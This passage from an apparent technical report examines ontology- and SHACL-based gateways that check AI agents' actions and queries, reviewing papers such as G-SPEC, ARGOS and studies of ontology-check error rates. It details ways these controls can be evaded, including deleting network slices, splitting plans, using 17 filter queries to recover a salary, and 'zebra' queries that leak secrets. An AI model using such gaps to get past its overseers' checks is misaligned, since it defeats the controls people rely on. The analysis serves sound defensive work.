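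The paper prints five of the shapes, and several of them don't match their descriptions. One is supposed to limit the damage from a single plan. According to the text, G-SPEC rejects any plan that reduces the network's total capacity by more than 20%. The network divides its capacity into slices, each reserved for a particular service, and the shape looks like this in shortened form:

```
:CapacityShape sh:targetClass :NetworkSlice ;
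    sh:property [ sh:path :plannedCapacity ;
        sh:minInclusive 80 ; sh:maxInclusive 120 ] .
```

The numbers are presumably percentages of the current capacity. The shape tests each slice separately, so it is stricter than the text for small changes. In a network with ten equal slices, halving one lowers the total by only 5%, but the shape blocks it. The shape is more lenient than the text about deletions, which are the most dangerous changes. If a plan deletes a slice, the copy no longer contains that slice and the shape has nothing to test, so a plan that deleted every slice would pass. The shape also doesn't stop an agent that submits several plans in a row. If each one cuts capacity by 20%, almost half is gone after three. The shop has the same problem with split refunds, and needs a log to detect them.

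Another shape is meant to keep two components, the AMF and the UPF, from connecting directly. The AMF handles connections from base stations, and the UPF carries users' data. The shape allows an AMF to connect only to SMFs, which manage sessions. But according to Open5GS's *Quickstart*, a guide to the software in the simulation, base stations also connect to the AMF. If the graph lists them among the AMF's connections, a valid network fails the check. W3C also applies such a condition only to the values found by following the property from the target, so the shape doesn't detect the forbidden link if the agent adds it in the other direction, from the UPF to the AMF.

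The shape that checks for stale data subtracts the time of a component's last update from the current time and reports a violation if the difference exceeds 15 seconds. The SPARQL standard requires engines to compare times but not to subtract them, as Seaborne explained on a W3C mailing list. Engines can add subtraction as an extension, Seaborne wrote in another message. In an engine without it, the subtraction causes an error, the query returns nothing and stale data passes. A component with no recorded update passes in any engine. It would be safer if the gateway calculated the cutoff time, so that the query only compared two times, and if another shape required an update time.

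Vijay and Ethiraj don't name their SHACL engine, so it is unclear how the experiment handled these cases. They store the graph in the Neo4j database, whose developer describes its SHACL module as covering a significant part of the language but not all of it.

G-SPEC's algorithm could block good repairs, because it doesn't compare the violations before and after an action. A failed component is neither active nor on standby, so the network violates the policy before the repair begins. G-SPEC then rejects the repair unless its first action changes that component's status.

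Vijay and Ethiraj assume that the graph is complete and the shapes are correct, and they warn that a faulty policy could let invalid actions through. They acknowledge that the graph can lag behind the network by 30 seconds and that, even with the 15-second limit, G-SPEC may approve an action based on outdated data during a "blind interval". They also expect lower scores in real networks, where failures occur that no shape covers.

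Experts checked the 88 shapes by hand. Language models could write some of the shapes, but they introduce errors of their own. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a model to translate 443 rules from a university in Thailand into shapes. For 351 of them, the model wrote a logical formula, which a program with fixed rules then converted into a shape. The system translated the other 92 directly from the text. A sample of 69 shapes scored 0.866 on F1, a measure that combines missing and wrong output and is 1 when there is neither.

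Some of the errors would be hard to notice. One rule requires students to pay tuition before each semester, but its shape only requires at least one payment, so a student who has paid once passes every later check. For 15 rules from European data protection law, only one of the model's property names matched the intended vocabulary. When Kaewsawee and colleagues gave the model a list to choose from, 11 matched. If a shape prohibits something by allowing no values for a property, but has the wrong name for that property, it never reports a violation.

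### Judging the queries an agent writes

The shop knows every tool its refund agent can call, but an agent that writes its own database queries can produce an unlimited number of them. *ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, November 2025) argues that nobody can write a policy for each possible query. Its system instead checks what a query does with each table and column.

The ARGOS ontology has three parts, which describe the database, the policies and the query. Before a query runs, software parses it and turns it into a graph. Every mention of a column becomes a node, linked to that column in the description of the database and to the part of the query where it occurs. An OWL reasoner then applies SWRL rules that mark forbidden mentions. SWRL is undecidable in general, but this isn't a problem here because all of these nodes have names.

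The paper's example is a query on a staff database. With a final clause added that most databases would require, it reads:

```
SELECT name, SUM(salary) FROM employees
WHERE dept_id > 10 GROUP BY name
```

ARGOS distinguishes between viewing data and processing them. The agent views the columns after SELECT because they appear in the result. It processes dept_id without seeing its values, because that column only determines which employees the query includes. This distinction would be useful for the refund agent, which needs the fraud flag to apply R8 but has no reason to show it to a customer.

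Suppose a policy prohibits the agent from viewing names. In simplified form, the rule that detects this is:

```
Prohibition(?p) ∧ agent(?p, ?a) ∧ scope(?p, View) ∧ column(?p, ?c)
    ∧ runBy(?q, ?a) ∧ mentions(?q, ?m) ∧ refersTo(?m, ?c)
    ∧ usedFor(?m, View) → Violated(?m)
```

?c stands for the column name, and ?m for its mention after SELECT. The prohibition and the query have the same agent, and the mention is used for viewing, so the reasoner marks the prohibition as violated. The agent receives the marked column and the policy behind it, and can write a new query without names. A prohibition on viewing dept_id wouldn't affect this query.

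Salaries are harder to protect. Pathirage and colleagues describe the salary column in this query as viewed, but their full rule applies only to columns outside a function, so SUM(salary) passes even if the agent is not allowed to view salaries. This may be intentional, since the total for a large department reveals nobody's pay. But this query groups the results by name, so each total is one person's salary. The company could also prohibit processing salaries, but that would block harmless totals too.

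An agent that may process a column but not view it can still work out the values. The agent could ask for the names of all employees called Ben who earn more than 50,000 euros. If Ben's name comes back, it can repeat the query with 75,000 and keep halving the range. For a salary below 100,000 euros, 17 queries are enough to find the exact figure. Each query passes because it only uses the salary as a filter, and ARGOS checks every query separately.

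Administrators can write both permissions and prohibitions in ARGOS, but the system converts permissions into equivalent prohibitions before it reasons, probably because SWRL is monotonic and can't derive a violation from the absence of a permission. If an agent may view only names, for example, ARGOS presumably needs a prohibition for every other column. If somebody later adds a column for bank details, the agent can read it until the conversion runs again, because no prohibition covers it. A gateway should repeat the conversion after every change to the database and refuse any query that includes a column missing from the ontology.

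Two of the seven printed rules also differ from their descriptions. The rule for tables that the agent may not process does not check whether the restriction applies to processing, so it also blocks all use of tables that the agent is only forbidden to view. The rule for processing restrictions on rows, such as a limit to customers in one region, checks for a viewing restriction instead. No other rule covers this case, so the query runs without the limit.

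The evaluation might miss such errors. Pathirage and colleagues wrote 25 questions the ontology should be able to answer, eight of them about analyzing queries and finding violations, and it answered all 25. A scan for common modeling mistakes found nothing critical. These tests show that the ontology can represent the cases its designers thought of, but they don't measure how often ARGOS misses a forbidden query or blocks a permitted one. The paper also reports no running times or tests with an actual agent.

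### How often an ontology check is wrong

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured both kinds of error. Their agents write SPARQL queries to answer questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, without changing anything. A check based on an ontology then accepts or flags each answer. The correct answers are known in advance, so each flag can be classified as a catch or a false alarm.

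An invented example in the paper shows how the check works. An ontology contains the axioms that only people have a birth date and that no city is a person. If an agent asks for Dublin's birth date to find out when the city was founded, the check flags the query. If it correctly asks for Dublin's population, the check flags that query too, because nobody declared "population" in the ontology. If it is asked who founded Dublin and wrongly lists people born there, the answer passes, because people have birthplaces and Dublin is a place.

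Seven language models each answered 210 questions three times, and 3,383 of the answers contained a query that the checks could examine. UniProt's publishers had written one of the ontologies by hand, a program derived another from patterns that occur at least five times in the data, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several from a summary of the data. For some of these, Orzechowski and colleagues masked the names in the summary so that Claude couldn't recall UniProt's published ontology.

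| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology written by the publishers | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Ontologies written by a model, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| Ontologies written by a model, names visible | 6.7% to 43.4% | 3.2% to 24.3% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% |
| Flag only queries that return nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% |

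About 15.5% of the answers were wrong. Per 1,000 answers, the publishers' ontology would flag 29 of the 155 wrong ones and 142 of the 845 correct ones. Only 17.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with the 15.5% expected from flagging at random, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the answers the data-derived ontology flagged, 29.9% were wrong, but it missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

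Orzechowski and colleagues fixed their main comparisons before running the test questions. The publishers' ontology wrongly flagged 15.7% of queries known to be correct, the data-derived one flagged 7.1%, and the masked ones flagged almost none. The comparison somewhat favors the data-derived ontology, because it can't flag a pattern that is common in the data it came from. A shop couldn't use this method to write its policy, because if employees had often approved their own refunds, an ontology derived from past refunds would accept self-approval.

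Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms from the published ontologies of several databases and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17, the query used a term that the ontology didn't declare, and in 11 the check treated a missing fact as false. Sometimes the ontology contradicted the data. UniProt's ontology, for example, declares that one property has decimal values, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers. On a private database whose data mostly used different names from its ontology, the check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching the names, there were more false alarms.

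Most of the missed errors had little to do with the ontology. The agent had usually followed the wrong path through the data or applied the wrong filter, and the resulting query still made sense. Orzechowski and colleagues also planted errors in correct queries. When they changed a query's meaning but kept its structure, for example by making it return the largest value instead of the smallest, the published, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of 245 errors. When they replaced a name with another of the same type, the published ontology caught 3.1%. The judge model, which was given the question as well as the query, caught all 41 changes of meaning it was tested on.

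The published ontology caught 60.1% of planted errors but only 18.9% of the agents' own mistakes, so testing with planted errors makes a check look better than it is. Most of the planted errors produced queries that returned nothing, which anyone can detect without an ontology, whereas the agents' wrong answers were almost always plausible. This is a further reason for caution about G-SPEC, whose 500 faults were all synthetic.

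When an answer was flagged, the agent got one more attempt. With messages from the published ontology's check, the agents corrected 28 wrong answers and changed 5 correct answers to wrong ones. With the judge's messages, they corrected 40 but made 83 correct answers wrong, even though the judge's flags were more often right. A check that is better at finding errors can therefore still do more harm once an agent acts on it.

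The check also caught a smaller share of wrong answers when the agent already had the same ontology in its prompt. When the check used the publishers' ontology, the share was 14.3 percentage points lower with that ontology in the prompt than with the data-derived one. An agent that has read the ontology probably avoids mistakes that contradict it, so the mistakes it still makes are consistent with it. If the shop puts its policy in both the prompt and the gateway, a low number of refusals may only mean that the agent has learned to write requests that conform to the policy.

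### From answers to actions

These error rates don't apply directly to a refund agent. UniProt's publishers wrote their ontology to describe proteins, not to judge answers, and whether an answer is correct depends on the question, which isn't part of the check's input. The shop writes its shapes to define what is allowed. Under R2, a large refund without a manager's approval is forbidden by definition, so a correct shape with correct data gets every case right.

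The causes of error do carry over. If nobody has connected "team lead" to "manager", the gateway rejects refunds that Ben properly approved, much as the check on UniProt flagged queries with undeclared terms. The ontologies also almost never caught mistakes that replaced one item with another of the same type, and the gateway can miss these too. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on order52 and the agent pays one on order53, which was also delivered and costs the same. Both orders belong to the right class, so all the shapes for R1 to R6 can pass.

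To catch it, the gateway would need a record of what the customer asked for from a source other than the agent. If the customer selects the order on a web form, a shape can compare that order number with the agent's. If the order number appears only in an email, a person or program has to read the email, and a judge model may be better suited to that.

A wrong action is also harder to undo than a wrong answer. Orzechowski and colleagues could let the agent try again after every flag because nothing had happened yet. A gateway can allow another try only for calls it stops. If it misses a wrong payment, the money is gone, and there is no empty result to reveal the error.

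The share of refusals that are false alarms depends heavily on how often the agent breaks a rule. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 refund requests break a rule, and the gateway catches all 20 but also refuses 5% of the other 980. That makes 49 false alarms, so about seven in ten refusals are mistakes. With a better agent that breaks a rule only twice in 1,000 requests, the share rises to 96%, although the gateway works as before. Orzechowski and colleagues cite a rule at Google that tools for finding faults in code must keep false alarms below 10% of their reports, because developers otherwise stop trusting the tools. On the generated questions, neither the judge model nor any of the ontologies came close to meeting this limit.

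The shop can measure its own rates before it lets the gateway block anything. It needs a set of real requests, including ones that employees rejected. Someone who hasn't looked at the shapes then uses the written rules to decide which requests the agent should have been allowed to pay. Each disagreement between that person and the gateway comes from an error in the shapes, the data or the person's reading of the rules.

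## Failures of ontology-based control in use

Such a trial can reveal errors before the gateway blocks or pays anything. Much less is known about what goes wrong afterwards. Researchers have found faults in real ontologies and tools, identified a faulty access-control design, and worked out attacks on paper. None of the studies below documents an ontology-based check in a deployed system allowing a forbidden action. The lack of documented incidents is weak evidence of safety, because few companies would publish their own access-control failures, and ontology checks on AI agents are still mostly research prototypes.

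### Wrong class hierarchies

A subclass link is only one line in an ontology, but it extends every rule about the wider class to the subclass. If somebody at the shop lists trainees as a subclass of managers by mistake, a trainee can approve refunds under R2, even though all the shapes are correct.

Much of the evidence on such errors comes from SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records that uses description logic. In 2011 its hierarchy classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, presumably because the pancreas is there, but did not classify a heart attack as ischemic heart disease. The reasoner's inferences were valid, but the definitions were wrong. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, had already found that the hierarchy mixed "is a kind of" with other relations, mostly "is part of". The shop could easily make the same mistake. An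 assistant is part of the management team, but if the ontology makes assistants a subclass of managers, every assistant can approve refunds.

A search of health records for a condition should also find patients with more specific forms of it. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how missing and wrong subclass links affect such searches. They took 407 missing and 48 wrong links that medical or terminology experts had confirmed as errors, and searched the diagnoses of about 7 million US patients.

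| Error | Search | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: osteoarthritis of the knee is a kind of knee arthritis | knee arthritis | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Missing: cerebellar ataxic gait is a kind of cerebellar gait | cerebellar gait | 33,246 | 33,249 |
| Wrong: every finding about thought content is a disturbance | disturbance in content of thought | 212,681 | 8 |
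| Wrong: every closed head injury is a closed wound | closed wound of the head | 201,061 | 193,926 |

One missing link makes searches miss 93% of the patients with knee arthritis, while another makes them miss three people. The effect also depends on the class searched for. Taken together, searches for knee arthritis and all the wider classes above it still find 97% of the patients they should, probably because other links connect most patients to the wider classes. Hao and colleagues also report that missing links cause a statistically significant drop in the share of patients found, but this adds little because a missing link can never increase that share.

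The 407 missing links are only a sample. An earlier method had flagged 3,228 possible missing links, and an expert who checked 100 of them at random confirmed 89. Repairs take time. Of 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in versions from 2015 to 2022, 368 were no longer missing in September 2023.

These were searches for patients, not decisions about permissions. In a policy, the consequences depend on whether the rule permits or forbids something:

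| Error in the hierarchy | Rule that permits a class | Rule that forbids a class |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | refuses allowed requests | lets forbidden requests through |
| Wrong link | lets forbidden requests through | refuses allowed requests |

Suppose the fraud team adds a class for customers who dispute payments in bad faith, but nobody makes it a subclass of flagged customers. R8 then doesn't cover these customers, so the agent pays them. A reasoner doesn't detect the omission because the ontology is still consistent.

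SNOMED CT's hierarchy already supports some safety checks. SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, describes a product from the drug-data supplier FDB that checks prescriptions against a patient's conditions, such as propranolol against moderate asthma. FDB keeps a small ontology of only the conditions that matter for prescribing, and reviews SNOMED CT for codes to link to it. SNOMED International reports no fault in its description. A small, reviewed ontology would be a sensible precaution for the shop too, since its eight rules need only a few dozen classes.

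### A reversed hierarchy in an access-control design

One published design shows how a wrong hierarchy can lead to wrong permissions. In role-based access control, a company gives permissions to roles, such as manager, instead of to people. In 2007, Chae and Shiri proposed classifying files in a hierarchy as well, so that anyone who may execute files in general may also execute each kind of file. Knechtel and Hladik (2008) found several errors in the design in *RBAC Authorization Decision with DL Reasoning*.

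To let system administrators execute all files, Chae and Shiri wrote the equivalent of

`SysAdmin ⊑ ∃canExecute.File`

Chae and Shiri's axiom for administrators means only that every administrator can execute at least one file. A reasoner can't conclude from this that an administrator can execute an executable file, because the one file might be of another kind. But Chae and Shiri also reversed the hierarchy with the axiom `File ⊑ ExeFile`, which makes every file an executable file. The two mistakes partly cancel out. The reasoner derives that administrators can execute an executable file, and it doesn't give managers, who may run only executables, permission to run files in general. The inheritance therefore seems to work, but if somebody later adds a correct rule that remote users may run every executable file, those users will be allowed to run every file on the system.

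The example results in the original paper denied some permissions that should have been granted and granted others that should have been denied. Administrators could execute files in general, but not system files, configuration files, local files or electronic journals. *Using OWL DL Reasoning to decide about authorization in RBAC* (Knechtel, Hladik and Dau, 2008) lists the differences between those results and its own. The more serious errors included letting operating system developers read and change executable files that they should only have been able to run. The reversed hierarchy was one of several flaws, so it may not explain every wrong entry. The design was a research proposal, and neither paper describes a company that used it.

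To repair the design, Knechtel and colleagues needed a way to state in OWL that every member of one class may act on every member of another. They invent an individual, a, and link all remote users to it with one property and all executable files with a second. A property chain then leads from any remote user to a and on to any executable file:

```
RemoteClient ⊑ ∃canExecute1.{a}
ExeFile ⊑ ∃canExecute2.{a}
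canExecute1 ∘ canExecute2⁻ ⊑ canExecute
```

When the hierarchy is ordered correctly, the reasoner derives the correct permissions for each person and file. It runs once, and the system looks up the results when somebody makes a request. If the reasoner can't derive a permission, the system refuses the request. The shop could do the same for stable permissions, but it would have to rerun the reasoner whenever a role or a class changes.

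Other policy languages share this weakness. If the software that supplies Cedar's facts wrongly lists a trainee as a manager, Cedar permits the refund too. An ontology has the advantage that a reasoner can list every member of a class. For each class that a rule mentions, the shop can keep one list of people or orders that must belong to it and another of those that must not, and compare both with the reasoner's results after every change. This check would reveal a trainee among the managers before the agent relied on the new version.

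### Secrets that permitted facts reveal

A policy can also fail by revealing something that should stay secret. Suppose the shop doesn't want customers to know when they have a fraud flag. A customer asks for a refund of 50 euros on a delivered order that has had no refund, and the agent refuses. The customer tries again the next morning, when the daily total starts from zero, and the agent refuses again. Anyone who knows the eight rules can work out that only R8 explains the second refusal, and therefore that the customer has a fraud flag.

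The usual way to protect an ontology's secrets is to show each user as much as possible, as long as the visible facts and axioms don't entail a secret. *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies* (Bonatti and Sauro, 2013) calls this the simple confidentiality model and describes three attacks on it.

The first uses knowledge that the ontology lacks. The secret is that John is a cancer patient. The visible data include John's social security number and the record of an anonymous cancer patient, user123, with the same number. The data don't entail the secret, because no axiom rules out two people sharing a number. But any reader knows that social security numbers are unique and concludes that John is user123.

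In the second attack, the attacker infers the secret from gaps in the data. A company lists all its employees and their departments, but hides who works in a department for classified projects. Since every employee has exactly one department, those listed without one must work in the hidden department. The customer who was refused a refund can infer the reason in the same way, by ruling out every other explanation.

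The third attack works on systems that filter answers instead of hiding part of the data. Suppose it is secret that every customer of the Riga branch is under investigation, so the system refuses to answer whether this is true. An attacker instead asks whether every Riga customer who is also a zebra is under investigation. The answer doesn't entail the secret, so the system gives it. But because the ontology has no axioms about zebras, a reasoner can prove this statement only if the statement about all Riga customers is true, so a "yes" reveals the secret. The system could reject questions with unknown words, but this would show attackers which words the ontology contains, and they could still use any known word that has no logical connection to the question.

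Bonatti and Sauro propose a stricter standard. For every secret, there must be an alternative set of data that would look exactly the same to the user but doesn't imply the secret, even when combined with the user's background knowledge. The alternative must also be compatible with what the user knows about the data, for example that every employee has a department.

A program called a censor enforces this standard by going through the possible facts one at a time. It hides a fact if either answer, yes or no, would let the user work out a secret. It doesn't consider which answer is true, because otherwise hiding a fact would itself be a clue.

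The result depends on the order in which the censor considers the facts. Suppose a company has three departments: sales, support and a secret investigations unit. If the censor considers the departments before the list of employees, it removes the investigators entirely, even from that list. If it considers the list of employees first, everyone appears on it. The censor then reveals who works in sales, but hides who works in support or investigations, so that a user can't tell those two groups apart.

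The refund agent needs this kind of cover too. If only flagged customers get a certain refusal, they can infer the flag from it, whatever its wording. The shop could pass every request that fails R8 to an employee, along with a random sample of requests from ordinary customers, and have the agent send both groups the same message after the same delay. Keeping the flags secret this way makes some ordinary customers wait. It also helps to withhold the reason for a refusal from the agent, so that the agent can't disclose it.

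The designer has to estimate what users know. Bonatti and Sauro prove that overestimating is safe, although the censor then hides more. *Optimized Construction of Secure Knowledge-Base Views*, by Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, presents a first implementation and its test on a healthcare example.

*A False Sense of Security* (Bonatti, 2023) identifies several later methods that still rely on the simple model instead of the stricter standard. One of them, in *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (Cuenca Grau and Kharlamov, 2015), uses censors that return as many answers as possible while protecting the secrets, for rule languages and the OWL 2 profiles. Different sets of data often produce different views, so an attacker who knows how the method works can reconstruct the original data from the view. The formal proofs in such papers hold only if attackers don't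 know the method, or at least don't know the ontology's axioms. Bonatti objects that the papers don't state these assumptions, which are usually false in practice. Some methods based on the stricter standard are vulnerable too, because they don't account for what users know about the structure of the data.

### Leaks that already happened

A filter cannot hide facts that are already public. In *Assessing the Exposure to Public Knowledge in Policy-Protected Description Logic Ontologies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital database that records patients' gene variants. The hospital's policy allows it to reveal a patient's variant only with consent, and never if the variant is sensitive. It is public knowledge that pathogenic variants are sensitive and that one variant, which can indicate cystic fibrosis, is pathogenic.

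| Patient | Variant | Consent | May the hospital reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | linked to cystic fibrosis | yes | no |
| Sam | linked to muscle endurance | yes | yes |
| Bob | linked to muscle endurance | no | no |

No record marks Ann's variant as sensitive, but the axiom implies that it is, so a filter that looked only for the word "sensitive" in the records would reveal the variant. If Sam's variant is public but his consent isn't, the hospital can make the public facts comply by publishing the consent too. But if a security breach reveals Ann's variant, nothing the hospital publishes afterwards can make the public facts comply again.

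Cima and colleagues study how hard it is to check whether such a leak has occurred. For the logic behind OWL's QL profile and certain restricted policies, a program can rewrite the check as an ordinary database query, so it is practical on large datasets. After a breach, the shop could run this check to find out which flags an outsider can now infer.

Commercial databases handle inferred facts more crudely. According to *Access control in RDF databases*, a set of course slides, the access rules in GraphDB 10.6 can show a user either all inferred statements or none. Suppose the shop hides fraud flags from the agent, but the ontology implies that any flagged customer is "high-risk". If the agent is allowed to see inferred statements because it needs to know who is a manager, it also sees who is high-risk. GraphDB also permits access when no rule matches, so to deny by default the shop would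 need a final rule that refuses everything else.

Oracle's database can put a security label on every triple. In Oracle's *Triple-Level Security*, inferred triples receive the label of the session that runs the inference. The administrator has to choose that session carefully, because a label that is too low could expose conclusions drawn from secret facts. Oracle also offers a finer-grained inference method for labelled data.

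Policies written without an ontology can also disclose secrets. A Cedar policy with the same eight rules would reveal the flag through the same refusals, and an agent behind ARGOS could work out a salary without any class hierarchy. An ontology makes the problem worse because its axioms allow secrets to be inferred from otherwise harmless facts. But it also makes some leaks easier to find, since a reasoner can test whether the visible facts entail a secret.

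### Software that gives different answers

Even when the hierarchy and shapes are correct, the result can depend on the software that processes them. OWL reasoners left many of the SHAcOWL test cases unsolved, and some of their incremental modes gave wrong answers after removals.

SHACL validators can disagree about ordinary data. *TIO-SHACL* (2026) provides shapes for an ontology in which telecom operators describe what they want from a network. Its developers ran their tests on the validators pySHACL, TopBraid and Apache Jena. In all 32 disagreements in the first run, Jena reported violations in valid files. The developers traced these to an extra shape built into Jena, which requires an explicit type for anything used as a function argument. They added the missing types to 36 files, and the validators then agreed on all 37 files in the tests that involve functions. This made the data fit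 the strictest validator, so the three could still disagree about other data.

Jena's extra strictness would cause false alarms for the shop, while the inference setting in pySHACL could cause a missed error. The developers of TIO-SHACL had to switch off inference in RDF Schema, a simpler relative of OWL, because it assigned things to the wrong classes. RDF Schema lets an author state that the values of a property belong to a certain class. Suppose the shop's ontology states that the values of approvedBy belong to the class Manager, and a trainee approves request17. With inference on, pySHACL first infers that the trainee is a manager, so the request passes a shape that requires a manager's approval, which it would fail with inference off.

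Validators vary more on recursive shapes, whose meaning W3C leaves open. *Common Foundations for Recursive Shape Languages* (2026) compares validators on such shapes. Many reject them all or warn that they don't support recursion. Four validators (pySHACL, SHACL-S, Jena and rudof) gave results consistent with a single semantics, apart from cases that ended in an error. The tests can show that a validator doesn't follow a given semantics, but they can't prove that it does.

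With a shared definition of recursion, validators would return the same result, but that result might still be unsafe. *sheval* (2026), a test suite for recursive shapes, contrasts SHACL with ShEx, another shape language that does define recursion. ShEx uses the greatest fixed point, so a node conforms unless something rules it out. Under this rule, Ben and Carla would both count as approvers even if their only delegations came from each other. That default may be reasonable for checking descriptions of data, but it is wrong for permissions.

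The shop should therefore record its validator, version and settings, and repeat its test requests, including the one with the trainee, whenever any of these changes. It could also run two validators and refuse any request on which they disagree, which would catch errors that only one of them makes. A company that uses Cedar through AWS relies on a single engine, so it avoids such disagreements, but the engine can still have ordinary bugs.

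### People who misread the logic

Chae and Shiri wrote "some file" where they meant "every file". Experiments suggest that such mistakes are common even with simple axioms. In 2014, Warren, Mulholland and colleagues tested how well people understood the most commonly used features of description logic. Most features gave participants no difficulty, but misconceptions about some were widespread. *Making Sense of Description Logics* (Warren, Mulholland and colleagues, 2015) looked more closely at "and", "or" and "not", at combinations of "some" and "every", and at functional properties, which can have only one value. It related the difficulties to psychologists' theories of reasoning, including the theory that people picture possible situations and may overlook some of them.

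Two of these features could easily cause errors in the refund policy. Suppose the shop wants to exclude trainees and contractors from approving refunds, and somebody writes:

`RefundRequest ⊑ ∀approvedBy.¬(Trainee ⊓ Contractor)`

This expression excludes only people who are both trainees and contractors, so a trainee with an ordinary employment contract can still approve. The operator inside the brackets should be ⊔ ("or").

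People can confuse the direction of a functional property. If R5 limits forOrder, instead of hasRefund, to one value, it requires each refund to be for at most one order. Ten separate refunds of order52 all meet that requirement, so R5 doesn't block the repeats. The mistake is hard to notice in testing because every normal refund passes.

Better notation can help. Warren and colleagues proposed changes to a widely used text format for OWL, including clearer ways to write a negated "and" and to show the direction of a functional property. *Improving comprehension of Knowledge Representation languages* presents three studies in which alternative notation improved people's understanding and task performance. The shop could also show each axiom to its author with two or three sample requests that the axiom allows and blocks, because a trainee among the allowed approvers is easier to notice than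 a wrong symbol.

Some of these traps exist in every policy language. In Cedar, for example, a condition that an approver is not "a trainee and a contractor" has the same flaw. Cedar avoids other traps because it has no axioms.

### Language models that write shapes

A shop without a logician might ask a language model to translate its eight rules. In *NL2SHACL-Bench*, Zhou, Bobet and Acosta (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 240 SHACL shapes or small sets of them from fields such as chemistry, invoicing and public procurement, each with a description in plain English. In one, the date of the supplier's order number on an invoice must be text of at most eight characters. Four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5) received 234 of the descriptions, along with the vocabulary they needed and one worked example.

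The models wrote almost entirely valid SHACL, and Gemini made no formal errors at all. They had much more trouble with the meaning, especially when a rule contained a condition or a path of several steps. Several of their typical mistakes would cause serious errors in the refund policy:

| Mistake | Possible effect on the refund policy |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the last step of a path | R3 requires the requester's own approval instead of the line manager's |
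| Leaves out a step backwards | R4 no longer finds the amount that belongs to the approver's request, so it compares nothing |
| Turns an "or" into separate requirements | every refund must be at most 200 euros and also have approval |
| Leaves out the type of a value | an amount entered as "80 euros" passes and disables the query for R6 |
| Uses a term that isn't a SHACL constraint | a validator may ignore the term, so the rule never applies |

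The first mistake, leaving out the step to the line manager, is the most dangerous. The shape for R3 then compares the approver with the requester, so Ana can approve her own refund and the gateway rejects a request that Ben has approved. The faulty shape is valid SHACL and looks almost the same as the correct one.

Zhou and colleagues compared each generated shape with the original in two ways. They generated sample data and checked whether both shapes reported the same violations, and they used SHACL2FOL and a theorem prover to determine whether any graph could pass one shape and fail the other. The sample data often didn't reveal that a model had chosen the wrong target, because a shape that selects no nodes reports no violations. The prover could detect this error, but it timed out on many of the procurement shapes. The benchmark excludes constraints written as queries, so it contains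 nothing like R6.

The test was easier than the shop's task in some ways. If a shape had no usable description, a language model wrote one from the finished shape and two people corrected it. That description therefore contained every detail the shape needed, whereas the shop's rules don't define what counts as delivered or when a day begins. The models also received the exact names of the classes and properties. But newer models may make fewer mistakes than the four tested.

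The shop could use the prover to check how a rule was translated. Two people or models would translate the rule independently, and the prover would test whether each version contains the other. If only one version permits a self-approved refund, the prover can show that the versions differ and which is more permissive. Somebody then has to consult the written rule to decide which is right. If the versions agree, they may still share a misreading, particularly if the same model wrote both, so the shop still needs its independently judged requests, including a refund that Ana approves herself.

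Translation into Cedar has the same weakness, as shown by the example policy that excluded refunds of exactly 200. Cedar's simpler language allows fewer kinds of error, but a model that omits the line-manager condition produces an equally permissive policy in either language.
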